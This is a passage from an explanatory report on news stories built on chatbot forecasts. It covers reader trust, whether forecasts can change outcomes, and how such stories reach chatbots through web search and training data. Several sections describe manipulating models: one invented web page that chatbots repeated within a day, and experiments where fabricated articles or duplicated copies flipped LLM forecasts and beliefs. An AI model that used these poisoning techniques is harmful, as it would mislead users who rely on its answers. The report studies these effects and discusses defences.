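The forecast behind a "ChatGPT predicts" headline can therefore come from quite different sources. The model may have produced it from its training and whatever team news it found. It may also have used other people's odds, as in Tom's Guide's *I asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to predict the Super Bowl* (2026), where ChatGPT listed the bookmakers' current odds among its reasons for picking Seattle. Or the chatbot may only be displaying a prediction market's price. Covers, a betting site, mixes the first and last of these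 in *NFL AI Picks Week 5* (2026). It says it "trained" ChatGPT to project the scores and based its betting picks on the latest Kalshi odds.

Readers who only want a good estimate are probably better served by a market price than by a chatbot's unaided guess. But they should know that the figure is a market price and when the reporter looked it up, because prices move with the news. A reporter can also get some idea of how much the odds influenced the chatbot's answer by asking the same question again with web search off, though the model may then rely on last season's teams.

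## How readers respond, and whether a forecast can change the outcome

Readers see that a forecast came from AI, but they usually can't tell whether the chatbot worked it out or took it from a betting market. Psychologists have tested how much an AI label matters. Their main experiments gave people advice or predictions directly, with no headline, reporter or publisher. The results may not carry over to news stories, because news readers also judge the outlet and rarely have to make a forecast of their own.

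### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below his actual weight, and could change their guess. Some read that an algorithm had calculated the figure, and the rest read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged those guesses.

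The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Scores range from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it completely. The algorithm label raised the average from 0.30 to 0.45, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Other tasks gave similar results.

| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on human advice |
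|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Same task, university sample | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Forecast songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Suppose a reader expects bitcoin to finish the year at $100,000 and then sees a forecast of $200,000. A weight of 0.30 would move the reader's estimate to $130,000 and a weight of 0.45 would move it to $145,000, so the label would change the estimate by $15,000. This is only an illustration, because the advice about the photograph was nearly perfect and people might give much less weight to a forecast that is double their own.

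A chatbot also doesn't quite match what many people mean by an algorithm. When the researchers asked 226 people what an algorithm was, 42% described mathematics, an equation or a calculation. One person said it should give "the same result for the same input exactly and consistently", which a chatbot doesn't do. A headline that calls Copilot an "AI computer model" may therefore lead readers to give it some of the trust they give to calculations, but nobody in these experiments saw such a headline.

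In another experiment, 403 people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the choice was between a statistical model and another participant, 88% picked the model, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. The instructions called the model "sophisticated" and credited it to experienced analysts, so these percentages apply to a model described favorably.

Experience in forecasting made people harder to persuade. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 American national security professionals on four questions, including whether Britain would begin the formal process of leaving the European Union by July 2017. The professionals discounted all advice heavily, however it was labeled, and were less accurate than the public after receiving the algorithm's advice. Discounting hurt their accuracy because the advice was mostly good, but it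 would have helped them if the advice had been a wild price forecast.

### After a visible mistake

None of those participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested how people respond when they do. In the first of five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers for a business school and forecast how well real students had done. Before the forecasts that counted, some participants saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts beside the true results, some saw their own forecasts beside the results, some saw both, and some saw neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

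People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Their average confidence in it was 2.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no results. Seeing their own mistakes had less effect on people's confidence in their own forecasts, which was 2.47, compared with 2.70 among those who had not seen them. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Yet people's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task, and 90% to 97% larger in a task about airline passengers. Of the 741 people across the five studies who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better. Even these people were generally less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. This difference wasn't statistically significant in one study of 410 people, but it was when the study was repeated with 1,036.

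The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the research by Dietvorst and colleagues either preferred the model or had no preference before they saw any errors.

This suggests that the timing of the result could matter a good deal for chatbot stories. Readers of a football column can check its forecasts every weekend. Those who saw Copilot miss four World Cup draws in a day might stop trusting it, even if it was just unlucky. Readers of a price forecast made in February for the end of December have ten months to act on it before they see an error. If the outlet never returns to the forecast, they may never see one. No experiment here followed actual readers for that long, so this is a guess.

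### Good news is easier to believe

A forecast's content may matter more than its source. For *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), researchers at the MIT Media Lab and Microsoft gave 238 people made-up predictions about their future investing. Participants first completed fake astrology and personality assessments and played a simulated investment game. They then rated three predictions, which supposedly came from AI, astrology and personality psychology. Half the participants, chosen at random, got positive predictions, and the other half got negative ones.

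Negative predictions scored 1.19 points lower for validity than positive ones on a seven-point scale, a larger gap than the 0.66 points between AI and astrology. In the study's reference group, women with a bachelor's degree, a positive AI prediction had an estimated validity of 5.10. Subtracting 1.19 gives 3.91 for a negative one, just under the scale's midpoint of 4. The paper's conclusion that people generally found the AI predictions convincing therefore applies more to good news than to bad. A prediction that XRP will reach $10 is good news to someone who owns the coin, though the study's predictions were about participants' own behaviour.

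The study is better known for finding that people who believed the astrology predictions also tended to believe the AI ones. After adjusting for age, education, gullibility and other traits, each extra point of belief in astrology was associated with 0.31 points more belief in AI, and each extra point for personality psychology with 0.46 points more. Analytical thinkers were not significantly more or less likely than others to find the AI predictions valid.

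Lee and colleagues call this "rational superstition". Another possible explanation is that some people give high marks to everything. Because the same people rated all three predictions on the same scales, that habit would produce a correlation even if nobody thought of AI as anything like a horoscope. Adjusting for personality may not fully correct for this. The effect of good or bad news is stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned it at random.

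### Forecasting with a bad assistant

Someone using a chatbot can question its forecast, unlike someone reading a forecast in an article. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues studied 991 people who used an AI assistant while forecasting six quantities for the end of 2023, such as the dollar's value in roubles and the number of commercial flights in operation. Schoenegger also led the later test of 38 prompts.

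One group's assistant was GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group's assistant was the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast.

| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Control, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
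| Superforecaster instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Deliberately poor instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The two forecasting assistants reduced people's errors by 24% and 28% on a standardized scale, and the difference between them wasn't significant. This was largely because of a single question, about the computing power of the bitcoin network. Without that question, people with the good assistant did significantly better than people with the poor one, who still beat the control group.

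This is odd, because the poor assistant was very bad at forecasting. When the researchers asked it the six questions directly, its answers were 13% to 471% too high, while the good assistant's were off by 4% to 55%.

The difficulty of the questions may explain the result. Few people have any idea how much computing power the bitcoin network uses, and their own guesses can be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The poor assistant's answer to that question was 57% too high, which is still much closer. People could also challenge the assistant, or ignore its number and use the rest of the conversation.

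A bitcoin price story is different because the reader can look up the current price. In the Bitcoin.com News example, moving from that price towards any of the nine published forecasts would have made the reader's estimate worse. The experiment also had no group working without an assistant. It compared people given forecasting help with people given a weaker chatbot.

### What investors say, and what regulators have documented

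GPT-4 Turbo is now three years old, and the label experiments are older than ChatGPT. Surveys from 2026 are more recent, but they record what people say, not how a forecast changes their minds. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in Britain, surveyed people aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them. *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio and 46% for the press. It also reports that 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated.

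Investment Executive's *Young investors welcome AI advice* reports on an online survey of 666 people, 73% of whom knew that AI can give incorrect information. Of these respondents, 56% trust AI and 46% trust the news, and a story about a chatbot's prediction combines the two. The survey doesn't show whether the AI label would raise trust in the article or the article would lower trust in the AI.

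Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, reported in 2026 that about one in five members of Generation Z used AI to make decisions about their financial future. It linked trust in unreliable sources to risky choices, including buying cryptocurrency. But nearly two thirds of the generation used social media for those decisions, so the link can't be attributed to AI alone.

*Using Artificial Intelligence for Investing* (2025), a factsheet from ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, warns investors that public AI tools may use outdated or incomplete information and have no duty to act in their interest. Investors who lose money by following these tools may have no ombudsman to complain to. ESMA also warns about apps that charge high fees for AI-generated "stock signals", and says that "no one and nothing" can accurately predict financial markets.

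The CFTC, the American regulator of futures and other derivatives, makes the same point in an advisory on AI trading schemes and gives figures for losses. Its main case is Mirror Trading International, whose founder took more than $1.7 billion in bitcoin from at least 23,000 people. He promised at least 10% a month from a trading bot, which compounds to about 214% a year. Very little trading took place, and some of the new investors' money went to earlier ones. These people lost money because a fraud used the idea of AI prediction to attract them, not because they followed a chatbot's forecast.

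Later warnings also concern fraud. The CFTC (2025) described criminals who use generative AI to make false identities and copies of trading sites, and the FCA (2026) found that a third of British adults had seen, in the past year, an investment promotion they believed used AI. Such figures provide little evidence about prediction stories. Neither ESMA's factsheet nor the CFTC's account of trading schemes describes an investor who lost money on a chatbot forecast published as news.

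There is just as little evidence about gamblers. Claude lost 18% on virtual World Cup bets, and nobody has shown that any reader copied them. People may read chatbot tips for fun or bet the same amount they would have bet anyway, so a large audience for the tips is not evidence of losses.

### When a forecast changes the event

If enough readers act on a forecast, they can change the outcome it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), this effect can make a forecast wrong or self-fulfilling.

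The idea that a forecast can change the outcome is older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes how the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would influence the economy and so invalidate itself. Traffic forecasts can also invalidate themselves. If an app predicts a long delay on a road, drivers avoid the road and the delay shrinks.

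In the 1950s three scholars, including the economist Franco Modigliani, found a way round Morgenstern's objection. A forecaster can allow for the public's reaction and look for a forecast that will be right once people have responded to it. Suppose a road's delay in minutes is

delay = 40 − 0.6 × forecast

Suppose drivers wait 40 minutes when there is no warning. A forecast of a 40-minute delay keeps so many of them away that the delay is only 16 minutes. But a forecast of 25 minutes keeps away enough drivers to cut the delay by 15 minutes, to 25, so that forecast is correct.

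At least one forecast will still be accurate after people react to it if the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast changes, and stays within the range of possible forecasts. When the forecast is the lowest possible, the outcome can't be below it, and when the forecast is the highest possible, the outcome can't be above it. Because the outcome doesn't jump, it must equal the forecast somewhere in that range. Finding that forecast requires knowing how people will react, which a reporter using a one-line prompt doesn't ask the chatbot to consider.

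*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can always find well-calibrated forecasts efficiently, even when the forecasts influence the outcome. But it warns that such forecasts aren't always desirable, because a forecast may be accurate because it caused the harm it predicted. The paper's examples of influential forecasts include economic forecasts that move prices and election forecasts that affect turnout. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) adds the example of Zillow, an American property site whose home value estimates influence sale prices.

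### A small token and a football match

How far a chatbot forecast could do the same depends on what it is about. A thinly traded token is the most favourable case. Many small tokens trade through an automated pool that holds some dollars, or a digital equivalent, and some tokens. In a common design, the price is the dollars divided by the tokens, and the two amounts multiplied together must stay constant. If a pool holds D dollars and buyers add B more, the dollars grow by a factor of 1 + B/D and the tokens shrink by the same factor. The price is therefore multiplied by

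(1 + B/D)²

In a hypothetical pool with $50,000 and 50,000 tokens, each token costs $1. A site publishes a chatbot's forecast of $1.44, and 200 readers each spend $50 on tokens. Their $10,000 multiplies the price by 1.2², raising it to $1.44. The readers' purchases made the forecast come true, so the chatbot needed no insight into the token.

The readers as a group have gained nothing, though. Suppose the first 100 buyers then sell, followed by the other 100. Ignoring fees, the first group gets back about $5,900 for its $5,000, the second gets about $4,100, and the price returns to $1. Anyone who owned tokens before the article appeared, including its publisher, could have sold at the top.

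The same $10,000 in a pool with $50 million would raise the price by 0.04%. Bitcoin and XRP, the subjects of many chatbot stories, trade in far larger markets than the invented token, so one article is unlikely to move them much. A forecast can also move a price and still be far off. If the site had forecast $10 and attracted the same buyers, the token would still have reached only $1.44.

A football forecast, such as Copilot's prediction that Spain would win 3–0, has no similar way to affect the score. Readers who bet on the prediction could still move the odds, because bookmakers may shorten the odds on a team that attracts a lot of money, and buying raises prices in a prediction market. The published chance of a Spanish win could then rise while the real chance stayed the same. Elections fall between the two cases, since a forecast might persuade some supporters that their vote isn't needed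 and others that it is.

### How to measure an effect

Stories about chatbot predictions could affect prices or betting, but this evidence doesn't show whether they do. The advice experiments measured people's estimates, ratings and choices of forecaster, not their trades, and regulators didn't report such an effect in their warnings.

Comparing a token's price before and after an article wouldn't settle the matter. Sites often write about coins that are already moving, as Finbold did when it asked DeepSeek about XRP after a fall, so the price change may have caused the story. A cleaner test would need a publisher's help. The publisher could prepare articles about 100 small tokens, choose 50 at random to publish on a given day and hold back the rest. If such tokens' daily price changes have a standard deviation of 10% and move independently, the difference between the two groups' averages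 has a standard error of

10% × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 2%

and the articles would have to move prices by about 4% to stand out clearly from chance. Tokens tend to rise and fall together, but a movement shared by all of them would affect both groups and largely cancel out. The publisher would also have to make sure that its staff owned none of the tokens.

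## How the stories reach chatbots again through web search

A chatbot with web search may retrieve a prediction story while answering a user's question. *ChatGPT vs Grok vs Perplexity* (Daodu, 2026), written for the financial site 24/7 Wall St., collects several chatbots' forecasts for XRP. Its headline ends "What AI Models Actually Predict for XRP Price in 2026", which shares most of its words with a question such as "What will the XRP price be in 2026?" A search engine is likely to return a page like that, and the chatbot that retrieves it may use other chatbots' guesses as evidence.

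### From a question to a retrieved page

*Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how ChatGPT searches. Between March and July 2026, the researchers put 80 questions to its GPT-5.5 Instant version, 20 times each. ChatGPT always reworded the question before searching. It usually ran a single search, collected about 23 main pages and cited six or seven. A slower version, GPT-5.4 Thinking, averaged 12 searches and 74 pages but cited about eight.

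The pages varied widely between runs. About 45% of the pages that came up for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs, and 8% appeared in 14 or more. ChatGPT was more likely to cite the pages that came up often. Two people who ask the same question on the same afternoon may therefore get answers based on different pages, and a prediction story could influence one answer and not the other.

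Web search is fast enough for chatbots to retrieve a prediction story before the predicted event happens. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC News reports (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Four of the six got more than 90% right. Over 70% of the errors came from retrieving the wrong page or nothing relevant, and a chatbot that found a correct source nearly always gave the correct answer. Chatbots with search are good at passing on what a page contains. This is useful when the page reports a fact, but when it is a prediction story, the chatbot may be passing on a guess.

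### Do chatbots cite these stories?

Nobody appears to have published an example of a chatbot citing a news story built on chatbot predictions, or a count of how often this happens. The closest example is in CryptoPotato's *We Asked 4 AIs How High Ripple (XRP) Will Go in 2025* (2025). Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, replied that XRP was "broadly expected to rise significantly" and referred to a range of expert forecasts. It was summarising other people's published predictions, and CryptoPotato printed the summary as one of its four AI opinions. If any of those forecasts came from a chatbot, Perplexity was already repeating a chatbot's prediction, but the quoted answer doesn't name the experts.

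There is better evidence on the related question of how often chatbots cite AI-written pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions to four chatbots and ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classified about 16% of the pages as AI-written. The rate was 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT.

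The true share may be higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%.

However, this measures whether AI wrote a page, not whether the page contains a chatbot's prediction. Pangram would probably classify a reporter's story about ChatGPT's World Cup pick as human-written, and it would count an AI-written page about vitamins that contains no forecast. The questions covered politics, health and the environment, not prices or sport. Of the websites that the four chatbots cited, 59% appeared only once in the data, which suggests that a site doesn't have to be prominent to be cited. That result should apply fairly well to prediction stories too.

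A reader usually can't tell from a chatbot's answer what kind of page it draws on. In one case from *Verified Misguidance* (2026), ten models gave the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while those from Perplexity and Google cited marketing blogs.

### One page about hot dogs

The BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed in early 2026 that a single invented page can change what chatbots tell people. He published an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and based the ranking on a South Dakota contest that never took place. He told Scientific American in an interview (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*) that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm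 a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the page took 20 minutes to write, and Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim as fact.

Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone searches for Germain's topic, so his page had almost no competition. A forecast for XRP competes with hundreds of other pages, so any one page is less likely to determine the chatbot's answer. A prediction about a small token or a lower-league football match has fewer competitors, which makes it more like Germain's hot-dog page.

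A Business Insider reporter tried to take the title with her own article, but failed. Germain thinks she failed mainly because other pages had already repeated his claim, including his BBC article explaining that it was false. If he is right, an article mocking a bad chatbot forecast could help keep that forecast in circulation.

### What a false news report does to a forecast

Two experiments have tested what happens when AI forecasting systems retrieve invented news. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) used 500 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench whose answers were already known, and an archive of 17.4 million news articles. For each question, they limited the archive to articles a web crawler had collected before the forecast date. They had a language model write false reports of events that pointed towards a chosen answer. The forecasting systems, which ran on small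 open models, searched the archive, rated the relevance of what they found, summarised the best articles and took the median of five forecasts.

In one of the three systems, a single false article arguing for "yes" moved 56% of the forecasts that had started below 50% above that line. Simply running that system again moved 12% of forecasts across the line. Five false articles moved 74% of the forecasts that had started below 50% up to "yes", compared with 30% for five neutral articles on the topic.

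The neutral articles may matter more for prediction stories than the false ones. The models' average forecast rose from 20% with no articles to 46% with three to five, although only 15% of the events happened. Almost any page about an event led the models to rate it as more likely. The models were also poor forecasters. With or without the news, each had a worse Brier score than it would have earned by answering 15% to every question, though that figure was known only in hindsight.

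More capable models are also easy to mislead. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 183 questions about shares and 308 from prediction markets and ForecastBench. In the main test, they put a false article first among the five passages given to the model. They counted a reversal when a forecast that had disagreed with the article switched to agree with it. They also counted how often any decision changed, to compare the false articles with genuine ones in the same position.

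| | Share questions | Prediction-market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing forecasts reversed by the false article | 82% | 74% |
| Opposing forecasts reversed without it | 17% | 5% |
| Decisions changed by the false article | 64% | 52% |
| Decisions changed by a genuine article | 22% | 17% |

Genuine articles changed decisions about a third as often as false ones. Zhang and Stadie conclude that most of the effect comes from the invented claim rather than from adding another document. But the false articles reported events directly relevant to each question, while the genuine ones were whatever real news the system had not already retrieved. A true report of an equally dramatic event might have changed the forecasts just as much, and should have. The models went wrong because they couldn't check whether the event had happened. When asked about each passage separately, they called 98% of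 the false articles fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones.

A system also has to find an article before the article can affect its answer. When the systems ran their own searches on the share questions, one that searched only once found the false article in 17% of runs. Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from published descriptions, and these versions found it in 88% and 90% of runs because they ran many differently worded searches. The archives the systems searched held only a few thousand passages, so the rates could be much lower on the open web.

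Sport was the least affected subject. A false article reversed 51% of opposing sports forecasts, compared with 88% in politics. The effect was also weaker for longer forecasts. On a set of ForecastBench questions about shares, a false article reversed 72% of opposing forecasts for the next seven days and 54% for the next thirty.

Average accuracy on the share questions barely changed, because about half of the false articles pointed in the right direction. The models' accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article pointed the wrong way, and rose from 46% to 86% when it pointed the right way. The models mostly followed the articles, and a chatbot that followed prediction stories as closely would be about as accurate as the stories. That might do little harm in football, where the four chatbots that forecast the World Cup did about as well as the bookmakers. It would do more harm with forecasts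 like the nine bitcoin prices, which were all too high.

Neither experiment used a story openly labelled as a chatbot's forecast. Lu and Zhang barred their article writer from mentioning forecasts or probabilities. The other experiment's share articles contained no forecast, and its prediction-market articles could quote invented sources' expectations but not state the outcome. A report that ChatGPT expects a company's shares to fall is mainly evidence about ChatGPT, so it provides less evidence about the company than a true report that it has recalled its main product. The percentages in the table therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of prediction stories.

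### Would the label make a difference?

Who gave an answer affects how models respond to it, at least in simple tests. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them what others had answered. On reading questions, the models followed a wrong answer from nine human experts 36.5% of the time, but 16% when the same answer came from nine other language models. Without advice, they were wrong on 10% to 12% of the questions, so the other models' answers had only a small influence. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), labels naming a human or an AI author also changed models' judgements of literary passages.

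If forecasting works the same way, the words "ChatGPT predicts" should greatly reduce a story's influence. However, the reading questions came with a passage to check the advice against. A chatbot has no such passage when it forecasts the price of XRP next December, and it may rely more on advice when it has little other evidence.

Models also follow some openly labelled forecasts. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models that received prediction-market odds in the prompt gave probabilities close to those odds. Following market odds is sensible, but a second chatbot's forecast deserves much less weight because chatbots tend to make the same mistakes.

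A prediction story also carries the name of the outlet that published it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people and places. The models tended to prefer the version attributed to a government body or a newspaper over one from a private individual or a social media account. A newspaper's name might therefore offset some of the credibility a story loses by naming ChatGPT as its source.

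Yet publisher labels made almost no difference to the forecasts in Lu and Zhang's experiment. The same false articles raised the probability by 0.215 when attributed to major news agencies, 0.212 when attributed to obscure websites and 0.214 when attributed to the outlets most common in the archive. The two studies may have reached different results because the 13 models had to choose between two named sources side by side, whereas the forecasting systems first summarized the articles.

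A chatbot's name could get lost in the same way. A system that summarises each page might keep "XRP could reach $8.50" and drop "according to DeepSeek". A system that retrieves short passages might leave out the headline, sometimes the only place the chatbot's name is prominent.

Even if the label survives, it may affect how a model describes a source without changing the model's answer. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) found that telling a model who had written an answer could change how reliable it rated the answer without having the same effect on whether it corrected a mistake. Zhang and Stadie gave models two false articles that contradicted each other. The models' explanations mentioned the conflict 83% of the time, but none of them hedged about the direction. A chatbot might likewise tell a user that ChatGPT's forecast is speculative and still give a number close to it.

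### An experiment that would settle it

A researcher could test how the named source of a forecast affects the system using, say, 400 yes-or-no questions that will be settled within a month. The system would first forecast each one without a prediction story. The researcher would then add a short article containing a forecast 20 percentage points above or below the system's own, with the direction chosen at random. Different versions of the article would attribute the forecast to ChatGPT, a human analyst, a prediction market, or nobody. A final version would have the same background but no forecast.

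The weight-on-advice formula from the photograph experiment would then show how far each version moved the system. Suppose the gap between the ChatGPT and analyst versions varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 15 points. Over 400 questions its average has a standard error of

15 / √400 = 0.75 points

so a real difference of about 1.5 points, or 0.075 in weight, would stand out from chance. If the two versions moved the forecasts equally, the system would be ignoring the label. If the ChatGPT version had no more effect than the article without a forecast, the label would be enough to neutralise the story.

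A second round could name ChatGPT only in the headline, to test whether the system's answers leave the name out, and a third could let the system find the articles itself. Every round should use a closed archive, because publishing hundreds of made-up forecasts would add to the problem being studied.

### When copies look like confirmation

Circular citation occurs when a claim seems to gain support from sources that all have the same origin. For example, a reporter might publish one chatbot's forecast, and a second chatbot might retrieve the article and give a similar number. If another reporter publishes that number, the two stories appear to confirm each other.

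Simple copying has much the same effect. Yahoo Finance carried the XRP story from 24/7 Wall St. on the day it came out, as *ChatGPT vs Grok vs Perplexity* (2026). The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted BitcoinEthereumNews' *Here's XRP Price for 2026 According to ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, and Grok*. A page from AskFuzz (2026) introduces parts of another XRP forecast with "As reported by ChatGPT AI", as if the chatbot were a news agency.

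Bayes' rule shows why copies of a report shouldn't count as additional evidence. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and a report of it is twice as likely to appear if it is true than if it is false. One report raises the chance to 33%. Three reports would raise it to 67% if each reporter checked the claim independently. But if the second and third reports are copies of the first, the chance should stay at 33%, because those sites would have copied the report whether or not the claim was true.

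Language models often fail to distinguish copies of a story from independent confirmation. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019 closely matched an article from another outlet. They then showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, backed by one report or by three identical copies from different outlets. In another version, they added a note saying that the copies were reprints of a single story.

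| Model | False claims accepted: one report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The first two are small models that can run on a personal computer. The note helped Gemini 2.5 Pro most, and that model's rise from 64% to 76% could be due to chance. But it accepted every false claim when the three reports had different wording, and 36% when a note identified them as rewrites of one story. A retold prediction, such as GOBankingRates' story based on Finbold's article, may therefore look more like independent support than an exact copy would. However, ten copies persuaded the two small models less often than three did.

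Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could outweigh a source's reputation. Their models preferred a government source to a social media account, but switched when the account's version appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same account. When two accounts shared one copy of the text, the models generally still preferred the government source, so repetition of the text seems to have mattered more than the number of accounts sharing it.

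A loop of this kind doesn't automatically push forecasts higher. In the earlier invented example, a chatbot's bitcoin forecasts averaged $100,000, and a reporter who printed the highest of five added about $17,400. Suppose chatbots with web search now give 30% weight to the latest published figure and 70% to their original estimate. After one story, their average rises to about $105,200. If reporters keep printing the highest of five, the average eventually settles at

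$100,000 + $17,400 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ $107,500

and the published forecasts settle at about $124,900. If reporters had printed typical answers instead, the average would have stayed at $100,000. In this simple model, retrieval spreads and enlarges the reporters' bias but doesn't create one.

### What could weaken the loop

Developers of forecasting systems can filter out pages that look false, or run the model separately on different pages and take the median forecast. Both methods greatly reduced the effect of a single false article in Zhang and Stadie's tests, but a determined forger could get round either one without much difficulty. The filter also removed about a third of the genuine passages.

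Counting copies as one source seems better suited to prediction stories. When Metales and colleagues showed models only one report from each group of copies, the share of copied lies the models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of true claims they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average. But retellings are hard to recognise, and the team's text-matching program failed to link any of the articles reworded by language models to their originals.

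Honest prediction stories should be easier to handle than forged news, because the publisher isn't trying to hide where the forecast came from. A chatbot could separate reports of events from other people's predictions before it makes its own forecast, and tell the user when a figure came from another chatbot. Publishers could put the chatbot's name and the date of its answer in the same sentence as the number, so a search tool that extracts the number is more likely to keep its source.

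## Whether the stories enter training data

A prediction story can also reach a chatbot through the text that developers use to train its language model. A crawler (a program that collects web pages) has to fetch the page, the page has to get through the developer's filters, and the developer has to train a model on what remains. Nobody appears to have traced a chatbot prediction story through all of these steps, but some developers have described their methods in enough detail to work out roughly what would happen to a typical story.

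A Cryptonews story from September 2025 is a convenient example because other sites copied it. Crypto News' *New ChatGPT Model Predicts the Price of XRP, Solana and Pepe* (2025), a copy on the site UAB Online, reports ChatGPT's forecast that XRP could rise from $3.00 to $30 by the end of the year. The story describes this as a 3× rally in one heading, "more than a fivefold increase" in the next sentence, and a 10x run, which is correct, in a later paragraph.

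### Crawling, blocks and licences

Many developers start with Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's free archive of web pages. According to *Common Crawl's Impact on Generative AI* (Baack, 2024), it has been one of the most important sources of training data for generative AI since 2020. A new crawl usually comes out every month or two, and the one for April 2024 held 2.7 billion pages. That is still a small part of the web, and Common Crawl's main crawl engineer told Baack it was "absolutely not true" that the archive contained the whole web.

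A crawl can easily miss a story on a small site. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) divided the sites in Common Crawl into six groups by how well other sites link to them. In the two least-linked groups, which include small businesses and personal sites, the median site had only 9 to 28 pages, depending on the sample.

A story is more likely to be crawled if other sites copy it. Suppose each crawl has a 10% chance of fetching a given page, independent of other crawls and pages. Over 12 crawls, the chance of fetching the page at least once is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. If three sites carry the story, the chance of fetching at least one copy is 1 − 0.9³⁶, or about 98%.

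Publishers can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, though a crawler's operator can ignore it. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The institute's crawler for academic papers obeys these files and doesn't bypass paywalls. Some publishers have gone to court. Advance Local Media, an American newspaper group, sued the AI company Cohere in February 2025 over the use of its articles in training. Others sell licences, and a licence for a newspaper's whole archive would normally include its prediction stories.

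Publishers that earn money from affiliate links want as many readers as possible, so they may have less reason than subscription newspapers to block crawlers. A block also covers only the site that sets it. If Cryptonews blocked a crawler, the crawler could still collect the XRP story from UAB Online.

### Extracting and filtering the text

After collecting a page, developers extract its main text and try to discard menus, advertisements and other surrounding material. This matters for copied stories, which often differ mainly in that material. The UAB Online copy is almost bare text. Cryptonewz's *New ChatGPT Model Predicts the Price of XRP, Solana and Pepe* has the same article, but with an advertising disclosure printed three times and a live price list. The list, apparently from late December 2025, gives XRP's price as $1.91. If the extraction program leaves it in, a model would train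 on a forecast of $30 together with a price far below it.

Next come the filters. The table follows the web pages for Olmo 3 from the first collection to the final training mix.

| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Collected from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion |
| After spam, length, repetition and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near copies | 9.8 billion |
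| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final mix | 3.15 billion |

About one in 80 collected documents reached the final mix. A typical page had a better chance than that, because crawlers fetch many pages repeatedly and the developers meant to keep one copy of each.

The Cryptonews story would probably pass the basic filters because it is in English, has about 900 words and consists mostly of full sentences. The developers also remove sites on a blocklist of spam and adult addresses, which might include a cryptocurrency site full of advertising. None of these filters checks whether an article is accurate, so the three different descriptions of the same price rise wouldn't get it removed.

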